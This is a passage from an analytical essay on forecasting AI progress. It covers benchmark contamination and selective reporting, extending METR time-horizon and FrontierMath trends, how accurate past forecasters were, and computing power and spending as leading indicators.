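A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. Critics accused Meta of this with Llama 4, and of entering specially tuned versions on leaderboards, though Meta disputed the claims. Private testing alone can raise a ranking. Suppose a company tries ten equally good versions of a model on Arena, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the company publishes only the best:

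expected gain ≈ 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

In March 2026 the top four companies were within 22 points of one another, so a gain of that size would have moved Google from third place to first.

### Extending the trend

Benchmarks become leading indicators when someone extends their trend into the future. Percentages are awkward for this because they can't pass 100. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. One remedy is to extend the odds:

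odds = score / (1 − score)

The best FrontierMath score was 2 percent just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 24 percent just after. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who then extended the growth in the odds of a correct answer to September 2026 would have predicted 55 percent by starting from the 24 percent score and 91 percent by starting from the 2 percent score. The actual score was 94 percent. The two starting scores were days apart, and the forecaster had no sure way to choose between them.

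A composite score based on many tests depends less on any one of them. Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts old and new tests on one scale using models scored on both, so the index can continue after a test saturates.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays experienced programmers to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and that the AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

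When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. Those two figures are consistent, because going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months is a 48-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which is about one every 3.6 months.

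### Would the extension have worked?

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. To extend it to the end of 2026, about 400 days after that release, a forecaster needs a doubling time:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days / doubling time)

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days using all data since 2019, and at 131 days using only data since 2023. These rates give 20 and 40 hours, respectively.

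Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, chose a figure between them. Her median forecast in mid-January was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. The faster trend turned out to be about right, although METR had also changed its tasks by November.

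The extension therefore gave almost a year's notice of roughly how long a task AI would be able to finish. As with FrontierMath, most of the uncertainty was about which past years to base it on.

### How solid is the time horizon?

The measured levels are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) gave 95 percent intervals of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The intervals were wide because the models failed too few of the long tasks. Time horizons can saturate like any other benchmark. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit.

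ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is about 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift the date on which AI reaches a given level by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used better programmers on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

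Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up before 2025, but it can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

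Developers can also raise the number by training on similar tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning, so one more success adds about 7 percentage points to the success rate there. The critique doesn't accuse developers of targeting the chart, since they have commercial reasons to train for the same skills.

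A bigger question is whether a horizon on test tasks corresponds to anything outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark trend implied 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure:

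26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

Part of that gap comes from the comparison, because Naam had to convert one index into another and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. But METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and results a computer can check, and its own research found that AI does worse on messier work. In the November update, METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

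Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, METR's trend will remain a good forecast of performance on checkable tasks, but not of how much work companies can hand over to AI.

### The record of the forecasters

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting political events, missed by the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The table combines some of his results with a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed:

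| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey: OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey: Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
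| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most. He attributes his misses mainly to hedging. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended percentages in a straight line. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

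Most of the misses in the table come from the same acceleration, so they are closer to one large surprise than to seven small, independent ones. The survey's FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and an earlier generation of forecasters also did well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts for 32 milestones, from a survey of 352 AI researchers, with what had happened six years later and judged them "just right".

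Forecasters have also expected too much. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and only 25 minutes at 80 percent reliability. In the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one reader took the 25-minute figure as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that projected four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right about 2025, but the best horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

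A forecaster who doubled every estimate would repeat Todd's mistake in the opposite direction when growth slowed. Forecasting a wider range of outcomes is safer. When the computer scientist Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 percent sure of, their answers were so narrow and so far apart that on some questions at most half could be right.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months. They had probably seen unreleased models, which gave them information that public indicators lack. They also have shares to sell, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

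### Chips come before models

Computing power increases before capability does, almost by definition, because a developer has to obtain chips, install them in a data centre and run them for weeks or months before it has a new model to test. The chips are also a cause of the improvement, so an increase in computing power can't just be a delayed reaction to the last breakthrough.

The relation between computation and performance has held in new data. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI's researchers predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. Only OpenAI could make this forecast. Outsiders rely on Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

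Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14. Larger amounts of computation still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. With fourfold growth in computation, the combined effect over a year is:

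4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 4 × 2.8 ≈ 11

A count of chips alone would capture the factor of 4 but miss the factor of 2.8. The estimate also covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains like o1's, which came largely from later training and from letting the model reason for longer.

The public figures for computing power are fairly crude. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Companies use many of those chips to answer users' questions, so part of the growth reflects adoption. A steady growth rate also can't show when progress will speed up, just as steady growth in generative AI patents could not show when ChatGPT would arrive.

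METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was helping to build better AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If so, a growing share of progress comes from AI's work on research, which a count of chips doesn't measure.

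Outsiders will have trouble checking this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Estimates of individual models' training computation are also getting less reliable as developers withhold training details. When Epoch AI can't estimate a model's training computation from its hardware or design, it sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Using that estimate to predict the same scores would be circular.

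### Money comes before chips

Spending gives even earlier warning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and built it a supercomputer, and OpenAI described GPT-3 ten months after the investment. Large listed companies report their capital spending every quarter and often announce plans for the following year, so analysts can learn about a data centre before anyone has trained a model in it. A patent application often becomes public after the product is released.

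The amount a company or country spends is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, while its best Arena score stayed almost flat. American investors outspent Chinese ones many times over during the years when Chinese models caught up.

Spending can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability. If chips cost 30 percent more, a company that buys the same number spends 30 percent more. Inflation distorted Moore's lagging series in the same way after the war. Some announced projects shrink or never open. Investment can also come after a success as well as before it, as when ChatGPT set off much of the investment that paid for later models.

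Spending and computing power are best at showing whether developers will have the means to keep improving their models over the next year or two. An extended benchmark trend is better at showing how far they are likely to get. The leads in this table are rough, and those for computing power and spending vary with how quickly companies can build data centres:

| Indicator | What it measures | Likely lead over capability | Publication delay | How it can be inflated |
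|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Research effort and openly shared results | Uncertain; topic counts mostly rose with or after past jumps | Days for preprints, over a year for some yearly totals | AI writing tools, rewards for volume, changes in databases |
| Patents | Research effort and legal strategy | None shown for past jumps; possibly years for a country catching up | Usually 18 months for applications, often over two years for grants | Subsidies, bargaining, one company's mass filing |
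| Benchmarks | Performance on chosen tasks | None for a single score; months to about a year for an extended trend | Days to weeks | Leaked answers, training for the test, selective reporting |
| Computing power | Capacity to train and run models | Months to about two years | Months for totals; developers may never disclose single training runs | Chips that serve users, estimates based on benchmark scores |
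| Spending | What companies expect to need | About one to three years | Weeks to months for listed companies, irregular for private ones | Higher chip prices, announced projects that never open |
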